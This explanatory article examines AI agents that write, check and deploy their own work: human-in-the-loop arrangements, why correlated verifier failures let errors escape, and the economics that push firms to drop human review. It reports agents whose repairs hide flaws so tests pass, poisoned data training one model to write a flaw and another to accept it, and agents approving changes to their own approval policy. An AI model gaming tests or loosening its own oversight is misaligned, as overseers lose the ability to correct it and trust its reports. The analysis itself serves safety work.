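# AI agents that generate, check and deploy their own work: what is lost when human checkpoints go, and why firms remove them

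## What a closed loop is and what the human checkpoints in it do

In a closed loop, AI agents produce a piece of work, judge whether it is good enough and put it into use, with no person deciding anything in between. An agent here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and spending money. The work may be a change to a computer program, a laboratory experiment or an adjustment to the training of another AI model. Most organisations have traditionally had at least one checkpoint in such a process, where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it. Some companies have begun to remove these checkpoints.

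People disagree about how much removing human checkpoints matters. Some fear that errors will go unnoticed and, in the extreme case, that people could lose the ability to correct AI systems at all. Others answer that the people at the checkpoints often checked very little, and that an automated check can do better. Much of the argument relies on the phrase "human in the loop", which covers several arrangements that have little in common.

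### One change, three jobs

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a small case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company's technical documentation misled a customer about which usage data a certain access key would retrieve. A product manager asked an AI agent whether anyone was already fixing the page, and the agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, or often its documentation, that waits for review until someone merges it into the version everybody works from. A second agent reviewed the correction and found nothing that should block it. A documentation reviewer, presumably a person, approved it. Another agent compared the change with the team's written approval policy, and the correction was merged that evening.

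This example involves three jobs: generating the change, verifying it, and deploying it, which means putting it into effect. Either a person or a machine can generate the change. The verifier can be a person, an AI model, a suite of automatic tests, or a proof checker that confirms a mathematical argument line by line. It judges the work against a specification, which is a statement of what the work should achieve. Here the specification was roughly "the page should say truthfully what the key does". Specifications are often no more formal than that, and sometimes nobody writes them down.

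Generating, checking and deploying rarely happen once each, in order. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists what tends to follow a pull request: the automatic tests fail, a reviewer leaves six comments, somebody else's change conflicts with this one. So generating and checking alternate for a while before any change takes effect. Deployment can have stages too. At some companies a merge sends the new code straight to customers, while at others a separate release step comes later and adds another point where the change can be stopped.

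A laboratory experiment has the same parts. A chemist writes a protocol with reagents, quantities and temperatures. A colleague checks it for hazards and asks whether the result would answer the question. Running the protocol is the deployment, because it uses up the reagents and can cause accidents such as fires, which can't be reversed the way a software merge usually can.

An engineer training an AI model might propose a new set of practice problems, try them on a small model, compare the test scores, and then add the problems to the full training run. That run also contains a much smaller loop. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, an automatic grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model, over and over, with no person approving any single adjustment. Few people would call this the loss of a checkpoint, since people never approved individual adjustments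 and an engineer chose the problems and the grader beforehand.

Whether a loop is closed therefore depends on the process in question. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

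### Handing the jobs over

Suppose one programmer on a software team writes a change, a colleague reads it, and one of them merges it. The team then lets an agent write the changes. A person still reads every line and merges each change, but there is now more to read. Anthropic remarks in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that most teams want a person to approve every change, and that this is easy to keep up with when people write every line.

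Next, an agent takes over part of the verification. It reads each pull request and leaves comments before any person sees it, and another agent fixes the faults and reruns the tests. By the time the human reviewer reads the change, it has gone through several rounds of revision and comes with an agent's review attached. The reviewer still decides whether to approve it, but is now judging less whether the code is right and more whether to trust the agent's review.

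For deployment, the team then writes a policy that lists the kinds of change an agent may approve alone, such as corrections to documentation, and sends everything else to a person. This closes the loop for documentation but leaves it open for the code that handles passwords. Products that work this way are already on the market. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), one of them can let a change reach the merged code without a person touching it. A team can then close the loop fully by adding reasonable entries to the list one at a time, without ever discussing whether to abolish human review.

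Even then, people still request the change and write the policy. An agent that reads customer complaints could make the request. The policy is more delicate. In the Anthropic product, it is a file in the same repository as the code, so changing the policy is also a change to the repository, and a careless team could write a policy loose enough to let agents approve changes to it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a theoretical article on agents that write, defend and attack software, Ghanem (2026) reserves decisions of this sort for people at every level of automation. His list includes changing the specification, replacing a model in any of these roles, and switching off a control.

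Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents a newer scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks, and an approver hears from it only when it is blocked or the situation is risky. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The examples at the observer level include The AI Scientist, which automates research.

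Ghanem's scale also has five levels, but he assigns them to actions rather than to agents. This seems the better choice, because a single level for an agent would not show that some of its actions need closer supervision than others. The same testing agent might attack an isolated copy of a system under light supervision but need explicit permission for each target it attacks on the live system.

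### In, on and out of the loop

A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop watches actions as they happen and can step in. A person out of the loop learns about them only afterwards, if at all.

A simple way to tell the first two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the work waits, and at most on it if the work goes ahead. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch, and argue that they differ in kind, although older scales treat the difference as just another step. On the scale they examine, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object before it proceeds. The two might look nearly identical on a screen, with a message and a couple of buttons, but if the person is out ill, the computer waits at level five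 and proceeds at level six once the time runs out.

A person can be on the loop in several ways, such as watching live or setting limits in advance within which the agents work at their own speed. Ghanem calls such limits an action envelope, a set of reversible actions that an accountable person has authorised agents to take without asking. He has in mind cases like blocking a suspicious connection, where an attack would be over before anybody had read the request. The person can still veto or halt actions inside the envelope, and inspects a sample of them later.

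Sources differ on whether reviewing actions afterwards counts as being on the loop. Baum and Laux count a weekly audit as a slow form of it, because the auditor can still change how the system behaves the next week. On Ghanem's scale, people who learn of an action only after it happens are out of the loop. Ghanem's label is more informative for an individual change, because the change has already had its effect by the time of the audit. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue that an action people can review only afterwards should be easier to undo than one that needed approval.

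*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise the use of force, and in machine learning to supply labels and feedback from which a system could learn. These different meanings probably explain some of the confusion when people discuss the subject. A person who clicks "approve" on an agent's request today may be doing all three jobs at once, quite possibly without knowing that the click is also feedback from which a system can learn.

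### Checkpoints that exist on paper

A person at a checkpoint can be in the loop by the definition above and still be unable to do anything useful there. For example, a reviewer might have forty pull requests to clear before lunch, not know the programming language, and have to explain any refusal to an impatient manager. The process chart would show a human approval, but it would be odd to say that the reviewer is checking the code.

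A real checkpoint needs a reviewer who can reject the work and has grounds for doing so. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how the law treats people in this role, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say this person needs "power, information, judgment, and time". Ghanem gives a longer, more practical list: the reviewer must be able to do the task unaided, see the evidence and the machine's uncertainty, have at least as much time as a competent reviewer needs, and have a tested way to halt the work. He also wants reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the machine's. Reviewers who see the machine's opinion first may repeat its mistake, in which case their review adds little.

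An outsider could measure some indicator of each of these conditions. The most telling is the override rate, which is how often the reviewer overrules the machine. If the machine makes errors and the reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer is not reviewing its work, even if the documented process includes a review.

A checkpoint that works at first can also weaken over time. When reviewers receive dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless, they pay less attention, a pattern called approval fatigue. The reviewer is not necessarily at fault when a checkpoint fails. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements depend on many technical design decisions and are prone to failures that the humans in them often cannot control.

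Baum and Laux argue that someone who must act for the process to run is a component of it, and so lacks the distance that oversight requires. By that reasoning, someone outside the process who is well prepared and able to intervene may protect people better than a bored approver does. This is plausible, but a gate, where work waits for approval, has one advantage that no switch for stopping the work can match. If nobody is there to approve the work, it stops instead of going through. The gate loses this advantage once someone is there who approves everything.

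### Four things a checkpoint can supply

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers might want a human in the loop, including less admirable ones such as protecting a job or having someone to blame. Four functions matter most in closed loops of agents. Ghanem treats three of these four as the work left for people once machines do as much of the checking as they can.

The obvious function of a human checkpoint is to catch errors. Some are plain mistakes, and others are answers that would be right in general but are wrong in a particular case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that rates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Catching errors is also the function for which a person is easiest to replace, at least in principle. It requires a verifier that does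 not share the generator's blind spots, and Ghanem concedes that a different model, a test suite or a proof can sometimes be that verifier.

Deciding what the work is for is a separate task from checking it. In the documentation example, the page promised something that the key did not do. The company could correct the page or change the software so that the key does what the page promised. An automatic comparison can detect the mismatch, but it would pass after either fix. The right fix depends on what the company wants to offer its customers. Every verifier checks work against a specification, and somebody has to own that specification. Ghanem claims that the choice rightfully belongs to the people the system serves, though they may well choose badly.

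A checkpoint can also settle who is responsible. Shavit and colleagues hold that for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, at least one human entity, a person or a company, should be accountable. People who expect to answer for a decision also tend to take more care over it. But people can easily be held responsible for things they had little power over. In 2017 the American destroyer John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had switched an unreliable new navigation system to manual, unaware that this removed safeguards, and the notice showing which station controlled the steering was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the system. The literature calls a person in that position a "moral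 crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

Finally, a human checkpoint makes the system easy to stop, because work halts there by default until someone approves it. Without the checkpoint, someone has to build a way to stop the system separately, which takes more than adding a stop button. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two of the invitations when its user shuts it down. Because someone then has to notify the two guests, Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they begin. They also suggest that agents time out at intervals until a person renews their permission, which restores a kind of scheduled checkpoint. Ghanem adds that the authority to halt has to come from outside the system, since an attacker who has corrupted the model may have corrupted every check that runs on it.

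Because these functions are separable, removing a checkpoint may remove one of them and leave the others intact. If a team replaces its documentation reviewer with a well-chosen automatic verifier, it may catch as many errors as before, or more. A named manager can still answer for the policy, and an engineer can still halt the agents. But the team may lose, without noticing, the moment when somebody would have asked whether the software needed changing instead. A team that keeps its reviewer but triples that person's workload still has a signature on every change, and so somebody to hold responsible, but hardly anyone is looking for errors.

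The size of these losses in practice is mostly an empirical question, and each kind of evidence on it has limits. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, though not whether the assumptions hold. Experiments on human and machine checkers can isolate a cause, but usually on tasks simpler than real work. Measurements of loops in use cover real work, but many things change at once and the company concerned often does the measuring. Incident reports establish that a failure can happen but provide little evidence of how often. Surveys, company decisions and laws show what people do with checkpoints under pressure, not whether the checkpoints worked.

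## Why a system that checks its own work misses its own errors: the probability model

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its results wrong, and the automatic verifier that checks them misses 20% of errors on average. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 2% of all results will be wrong but still pass. Ghanem argues that verification standards for software implicitly rely on this calculation. The calculation is valid only if the verifier catches this agent's errors as often as it catches errors in general. That is doubtful, because a case that is hard to get right is often hard to check too.

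### The Eckhardt and Lee model

The probability model dates from the 1980s, when some engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would use whichever output most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, a wrong majority would be extremely rare. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

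They explain the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25% of trials. The actual figure is 26%. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that both were tossed under the condition that favours tails.

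The difference is trivial with coins, but it can become enormous when failures are rare and a few inputs account for most of them. Under a distribution of failures that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable, a vote among five versions fails about a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Eckhardt and Lee had little data, but Knight and Leveson later found that 27 independently written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

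Ghanem applies the model to AI pipelines by putting a generator and a verifier in the place of two programmers. For any case x, let b(x) be the chance that the generator makes an error and t(x) the chance that the verifier misses it. E[b] and E[t] are the averages of these chances over all the cases the system meets, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. The escape rate, which is the share of all results that are flawed and still pass, is then:

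escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The product E[b] × E[t] is the 2% from the simple calculation. The covariance, Cov(b, t), measures how much the two chances rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if the verifier tends to be weakest where the generator errs most, negative if the verifier tends to be strongest there, and zero if the two chances are unrelated.

An invented example shows how much the covariance can matter:

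| Cases | Share of all cases | Generator errs (b) | Verifier misses the error (t) | Flawed result escapes (b × t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Average | | 10% | 20% | 4% |

The average error and miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but 4% of results now contain an error that the check misses, instead of 2%. The covariance accounts for the other two percentage points. Nine in ten of the missed errors come from the hard fifth of the cases, which nobody could tell from the averages alone.

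The coincident-failure ratio is the escape rate divided by the rate that independence predicts, which here is 4% / 2% = 2. This verifier misses 20% of flaws planted across a representative set of cases, but 40% of the flaws the generator produces. Ghanem proposes to measure the ratio by comparing these two miss rates separately for each class of fault, and to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. A verifier could be independent of the generator on memory errors and still share its blind spots about which users may see which data.

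A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the verifier catches errors best where the generator makes the most of them. A verifier that approves everything also has a ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio doesn't measure how good a verifier is and should be reported with the escape rate.

Ghanem hypothesizes that generators and verifiers with a common origin have a ratio above 1. He finds this consistent with related measurements on models that judge other models' work and on separately generated programs. For example, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) counted 429 coinciding failures among 48 agent-written programs, where about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

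### Adding more verifiers

Adding a second verifier helps less when it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose the team in the example adds one that also misses 10% of errors in routine cases and 60% in hard ones. If the two verifiers missed errors independently, 0.4% of results would be undetected errors. The actual figure is 2.2%, and almost all of the remaining errors are in hard cases, where each further verifier of this kind would catch only 40% of the errors that reach it.

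Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models what happens as more checks are added. Errors that reach a late check have already passed the earlier ones, so they are unusually likely to get past this sort of verifier. In one calculation, half the answers are correct initially, and each check catches 70% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be correct. With a moderate correlation, the figure is 95.3%, which means about twenty times as many wrong answers. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real system.

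If some errors fool this type of verifier every time, there is also a limit to the share of errors that repeated checks can catch. Suppose 10% of results are wrong and one in ten of those errors fools every verifier of this type. Then those errors, which make up 1% of all results, will pass however many checks the team runs.

More checks can even make the results worse. Verifiers sometimes reject good work, such as correct code in an unusual style, and when work must pass every check, each added check is another chance to reject it. Han shows that if correct answers that nearly always pass are rarer than errors that nearly always pass, then beyond some point each new check removes a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining errors. The proportion of correct answers among those that survive then falls, even though each check, taken alone, accepts correct answers more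 often than wrong ones.

### What the generator and the verifier share

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems in a pipeline can share, each of which can make both systems fail on the same cases. Buying the verifier from a different vendor addresses only some of the six.

| What they share | How it produces common failures | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same idea of what normal code looks like, including its usual faults | Rarely, since vendors train on much of the same public material |
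| Model lineage | Models with a common ancestor tend to make nearly the same errors | Partly, since two vendors may build on the same base model |
| Training procedure | Both pick up the same habits, and a model may favour its own writing when it judges | Mostly, though vendors often test on the same benchmarks |
| Tools and context | One misleading document or bad setting affects both | Not if both still run in the same setup |
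| Method of checking | Both judge by patterns learned from examples | No |
| Specification | Work that follows a mistaken specification passes every check against it | No |

Suppose that a lot of public code checks whether a user has logged in but not whether the requested document belongs to that user. A generator trained on this code will tend to leave out the second check, and a verifier trained on it will tend to miss the omission. Another company's verifier may well miss it too if it was trained on the same code. Shared training data could also help an attacker, because poisoned examples in a public collection could train one model to write a flaw and another to accept it.

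Ghanem's criticism of existing standards follows from this. The criteria in IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for independent verification, are whether the verifying organisation is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. A verifier can meet all three and still license the same model as the developer. The criteria made sense when people did the checking, because a separate team with its own budget has less reason to approve bad work, but they do little about blind spots that come with the model.

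The formula may also underestimate how many errors escape a closed loop. It assumes that, within any single case, the generator and the verifier fail independently, which is unlikely when the same agent writes both a fix and the test for it. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the test will probably contain the same misunderstanding. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes it as normal in coding agents for the fix and the evidence for it to come from the same model in the same run. It proposes that a separate agent write the tests without seeing the attempted fix, and that the tests stay unchanged while the first agent revises its code. This removes the correlation that comes from sharing a run, but not any that comes from learning from the same data.

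### What repair does to the escape rate

So far the verifier has only accepted or rejected results. In most agent loops, the generator also revises rejected work until it passes. It fixes some of the faults the verifier detected, but for others it changes the work just enough that the verifier no longer detects them.

In the favourable case, the verifier fails independently of the generator. Of all results, 10% are wrong, and the verifier catches 8% and misses 2%. If the agent properly repairs every error caught, the escape rate stays at 2%. If a quarter of the repairs only conceal the flaw, another 2% of results pass while still wrong, and the escape rate rises to 4%, the same increase that correlation caused in the earlier example. The correlated verifier catches only 6% and misses 4%, so with the same share of failed repairs its escape rate would be 5.5%. This is still better than the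 10% that would escape without verification, but the hidden flaws may now be harder for anyone else to find.

The quarter is an assumption, but concealment of this kind does occur. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that built an operating-system command from user text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent assigned to repair it limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they tried only harmless text.

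Across 1,030 runs, Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 failures in which the agent's code passed the tests but kept or introduced a vulnerability. In about three in ten of these, the agent had introduced the vulnerability. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, on tasks chosen for their security problems, so the rate should not be read as typical of current agents. The study also found that AI reviewers did not stop these failures, but this partly reflects how failures were counted, since a flaw that a reviewer caught and fixed would not have been included.

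Revision can also damage work that was already right. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a condition for when this damage outweighs the fixes. Suppose another revision would fix a wrong program 40% of the time and break a correct one 10% of the time. If more than 80% of the programs are already correct, the revision does more harm than good on average, because there are so many more correct programs to break than wrong ones to fix. In their experiment, a small model had to keep revising its solutions to 30 short programming problems. When it received up-to-date test results, 82% of its programs were correct after one revision and only 67% after two, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 85%.

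The experiment deliberately exaggerates the danger, since a real agent would normally stop once the tests passed. But an agent whose verifier wrongly rejects a correct program is in much the same position as the experiment's model. Some of the damage came from old error reports, which led the model to "fix" a fault it had already fixed and so bring it back. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping the last version that passed and tying each test result to the exact version of the code that produced it.

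According to *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), repeated repair tends to make progress when the verifier's report points to a specific place and the changes stay small. When the report is vague, the changes spread across files, and later rounds undo side effects instead of removing the original cause.

Repair can also remove the disagreement that would have revealed a problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) considers two versions of a program whose developers compare the outputs and fix whatever makes them differ. In the worst case, whenever both versions are wrong, they give the same wrong output, so the comparison never reveals the error. The fixes then make each version better, but the pair fails exactly as often as before. Similarly, when an agent and an AI reviewer go back and forth until they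 agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the work is right, because the process would not have stopped without it.

### People, other models, analysers and proofs

None of this shows that the verifier has to be a person. People share blind spots too, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Ghanem accepts this but replies that the relevant measure is the covariance between the verifier's errors and those of this particular generator. A human reviewer learned to program differently from a language model, so the two should fail on different cases more often than two language models would.

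Ghanem's reply is plausible, but his evidence for it is indirect. It comes from studies of inputs altered to fool trained classifiers. Such inputs mislead people only slightly, and only when people have very little time to look. Ordinary programming mistakes are different because language models learned to write code from code that people wrote, including faults that human reviewers had let through. A human reviewer may well miss some of the same faults when a model reproduces them. Ghanem himself says that we should measure a person's independence rather than assume it.

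Using models from different vendors and lineages is the most direct technical remedy, and it almost certainly helps somewhat. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review research on separately written programs and find clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. The benefit is limited for AI models because they learned from overlapping data and all judge by learned patterns, so an input that fools one has a fair chance of fooling another.

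Changing the method of checking can catch more errors than changing the model. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that using the same method twice always finds fewer faults than it would if the two checks were independent, unless every fault is equally easy for that method to find. Two different methods can find more faults than independence predicts if each is good at finding the faults that are hard for the other.

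Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing what it did. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one particular fault, but only 15% of the readers did. Another fault was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From these rates they calculated that two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of the faults in that program undetected and two rounds of testing 32.9%, while one round of each would leave 17.9%. That is better than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In the first program the combination did very slightly worse than expected under independence, but still better than repeating either method.

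In the invented example, adding a second verifier with the same blind spots as the first lowers the escape rate from 4% to 2.2%. Adding a different kind of verifier, which misses 30% of errors in routine and hard cases alike, lowers it to 1.2%, even though this verifier misses more errors on average than the first. A team that chose its second verifier by average accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one.

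Static analysers, which examine code for known kinds of fault without running it, and proof checkers are even more independent of the generator, because neither learned from the data that shaped it. A tool that detects every memory error does not miss the ones a language model tends to make. For the faults they cover, these tools restore the independence that a loop of similar models lacks, and Ghanem prefers them to learned verifiers wherever they exist.

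Their weakness is that they cover only some kinds of error. An analyser can have a miss rate of zero for memory errors and 100% for everything else, including mistakes about who may see which data. A proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but only for the stated property, and it depends on assumptions about the machine. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification, for example, assumes that the hardware, compiler and start-up code behave correctly.

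### When the specification is wrong

If the specification is wrong, a good generator will follow it and a good verifier of any of these kinds will approve the result. Popov and Littlewood describe an equivalent problem for human teams, in which every team receives the same mistaken instruction and all their programs fail on the inputs it affects. In the model, the generator's error rate and the verifier's miss rate are both 100% on the affected cases, measured against what people wanted. Adding verifiers does not help, and the coincident-failure ratio will not reveal the problem unless somebody who knows the real requirement has included such cases among the planted flaws.

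The mistake can be subtle. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, most programmers would write a program that returns 1, 2, 3. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which would leave 1, 3. Both programs look right and could pass a careless test. The paper proposes that AI systems translate such requests into precise statements that a machine can check.

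Writing a request as a formal specification exposes its ambiguity, but the specification can still be wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides producing verified software into writing a formal specification from the user's request, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. A proof checker can automatically determine whether the proof is valid, but the usual automatic check on the specification establishes only that it is well formed. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. This specification is well formed, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

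An AI model could probably spot that error. It could also read the specification alongside the customer's emails and point out where they conflict, which a proof checker can't do. This is consistent with Ghanem's claim that no check of the finished work can detect a wrong specification, because the model would be checking the specification itself. But the emails are also only a written statement of what people want, and they may be as incomplete as the specification. Researchers who test AI-written specifications can compare them with a hidden reference that somebody has already judged correct. A real project usually has no such reference, and in a closed loop the work doesn't stop for anyone who could say what the reference should contain.

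## Why firms remove human checks: the economic models

Human review delays work, and the delay matters more as agents get faster. Suppose a programmer takes 8 hours to write a change, a colleague takes 2 hours to review it, and an automated review would take 0.1 hours. Replacing the colleague's review shortens the cycle from 10 hours to 8.1, making it 1.2 times as fast. A manager might well decide that this gain isn't worth the risk. If agents then write the change in half an hour, the colleague's review takes up four-fifths of the cycle instead of a fifth, and replacing it shortens the cycle from 2.5 hours to 0.6, making it 4.2 times as fast.

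The firm also runs short of reviewers. A programmer who writes one change a day takes up two hours of a colleague's time for review. An agent that writes one every half hour produces 16 in an eight-hour day, enough to keep four reviewers busy full-time.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the gain. A team can work on other changes while one waits for review, so a slow review delays each change more than it reduces total output. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also argues that the work of checking moves elsewhere, because someone still has to set the limits of the agents' authority beforehand and check and repair the results afterwards. If dropping the review caused an average of one extra hour of repairs per change, the gain would fall from 4.2 times to about 1.6 times. But that hour may come months later and fall to a different team, so the manager who dropped the review may never count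 it.

### Two costs and four kinds of task

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this imbalance at the centre of a model of the whole economy. For every task they compare two costs with two thresholds. A firm automates a task if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if the check costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay to check that task. In simplified form, the two costs are:

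cost to automate = difficulty of the task / effective computing power

cost to verify = verifier's wage × feedback delay / verifier's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is good. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if reading the work takes only an hour, because whoever approved the result is responsible for it throughout that time. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict how the work will turn out.

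Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks. Agents can do 60 of them for less than a person's wage, people can afford to verify 50, and 35 tasks meet both conditions. The tasks then fall into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: 35 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 tasks |
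| **A person is cheaper than an agent** | Human Artisan Zone: 15 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 25 tasks |

The verifiable share is the 35% in the first cell. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, here 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points. This gap understates the problem. The Runaway Risk Zone contains 25% of tasks, but the subtraction offsets some of them with the 15% that people can afford to verify but agents can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the size of the risk zone as the real source of danger.

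A firm can have good reason to deploy agents in that zone. Suppose a person does a task for 50 dollars, an agent does it for 5, and a proper check of the agent's result costs 60. The agent costs 65 dollars with the check, which is more than the person, but only 5 without it. The firm will skip the check if it expects to pay an average of less than 45 dollars per task for failures, however much they cost anyone else. In the model, a firm that pays for none of the damage cuts its verification budget to the minimum. If it pays for some, it has more reason to verify as it deploys more agents.

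Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a cost that falls on people outside the decision. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of agent labour by the share that goes unverified and by the degree to which agents depart from what people intended. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, 20% of it is unverified and the departure is 10%, then 20 hours of work only look productive. Like multiplying average error rates, this calculation probably understates the harm, because agents are likely to go wrong more often on tasks that are too expensive to check.

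The model's prediction that the gap will widen follows largely from its two formulas. The first divides every task's difficulty by computing power, so if computing power grows without limit, agents eventually do every task more cheaply than people. The second doesn't include computing power, so human verification falls behind. Catalini and colleagues consider using AI as the verifier, which would make checks cheaper too, but they add a penalty for correlated failure, which they assume to be much larger than 1. They don't estimate that penalty, the two cost curves or the size of the gap from data. They present their analysis of how firms over-deploy agents as a sketch, with the full formal treatment still to come.

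Early adoption is at least consistent with Catalini and colleagues' account. They point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. But better tools for inspecting an agent's work could also make longer tasks easy to verify. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, and nobody has shown that agents' abilities must improve faster than the tools.

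### Where the next verifiers come from

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over juniors' routine work, fewer people will later have the experience to check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, routine work and simulated practice add to the stock of experience, and a fixed proportion of it is lost each year.

Suppose a profession loses 10% of its experience each year and gains 10 units a year from routine work. Its stock of experience then stays at 100 units. If agents take over half the routine work, the yearly gain falls to 5 and the stock eventually settles at 50. At unchanged wages, every check would then cost twice as much. But the decline is slow, with the stock still at about 80 after five years and about 68 after ten. The firm saves on junior salaries immediately, while the shortage of experts comes much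 later. It may also hope to hire experts trained elsewhere, but this fails if every firm relies on it.

Simulated practice could fill the gap. In this example, 5 units a year would keep the stock at 100, but someone has to pay for practice that produces nothing to sell. Catalini and colleagues also see a limit to what simulation can teach, since agents could learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. Experts who check agents speed up that learning, because their corrections become training data for the next generation of agents.

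Whether losing experience makes verification more expensive depends on wages. The core model holds wages fixed, so checks cost more when verifiers have less experience. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience, so the most experienced verifiers cost more per check. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper, unless scarcity pushed up the wages of the remaining experts. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

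Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in an August 2026 update. These figures measure employment, and it would take years to find out whether employing fewer juniors leads to a shortage of competent reviewers in the profession.

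### A review worth keeping that the firm drops

Dropping a human review can save a firm money and still do harm overall. Suppose a review costs 100 dollars a change and catches a flaw in 3% of changes. Each flaw that gets through costs the firm 2,000 dollars and costs society 10,000 dollars in total, including the firm's share. On average, the review saves the firm 60 dollars a change, which is less than it costs, but it prevents 300 dollars of total losses.

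| Per change | The firm alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage that the review prevents | 3% × 2,000 = 60 dollars | 3% × 10,000 = 300 dollars |
| Cost of the review | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Net value of the review | −40 dollars | +200 dollars |

The firm saves 40 dollars a change by dropping the review, while customers and other outsiders lose 240. This can happen even when everyone at the firm is careful and understands the risk.

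The firm would keep the review if each flaw cost it more than about 3,333 dollars, because 3% of that is 100. So it needs to bear only a third of the total damage. It would also keep the review if a reviewer could do the same job for less than 60 dollars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes it a design principle that verification must cost less than uncritical acceptance. It describes a website whose agents cannot publish anything themselves. They submit each piece of work as a list of changes, and a program checks the format before a person reviews it. The reviewer can presumably work faster without having to find the changes or check the format.

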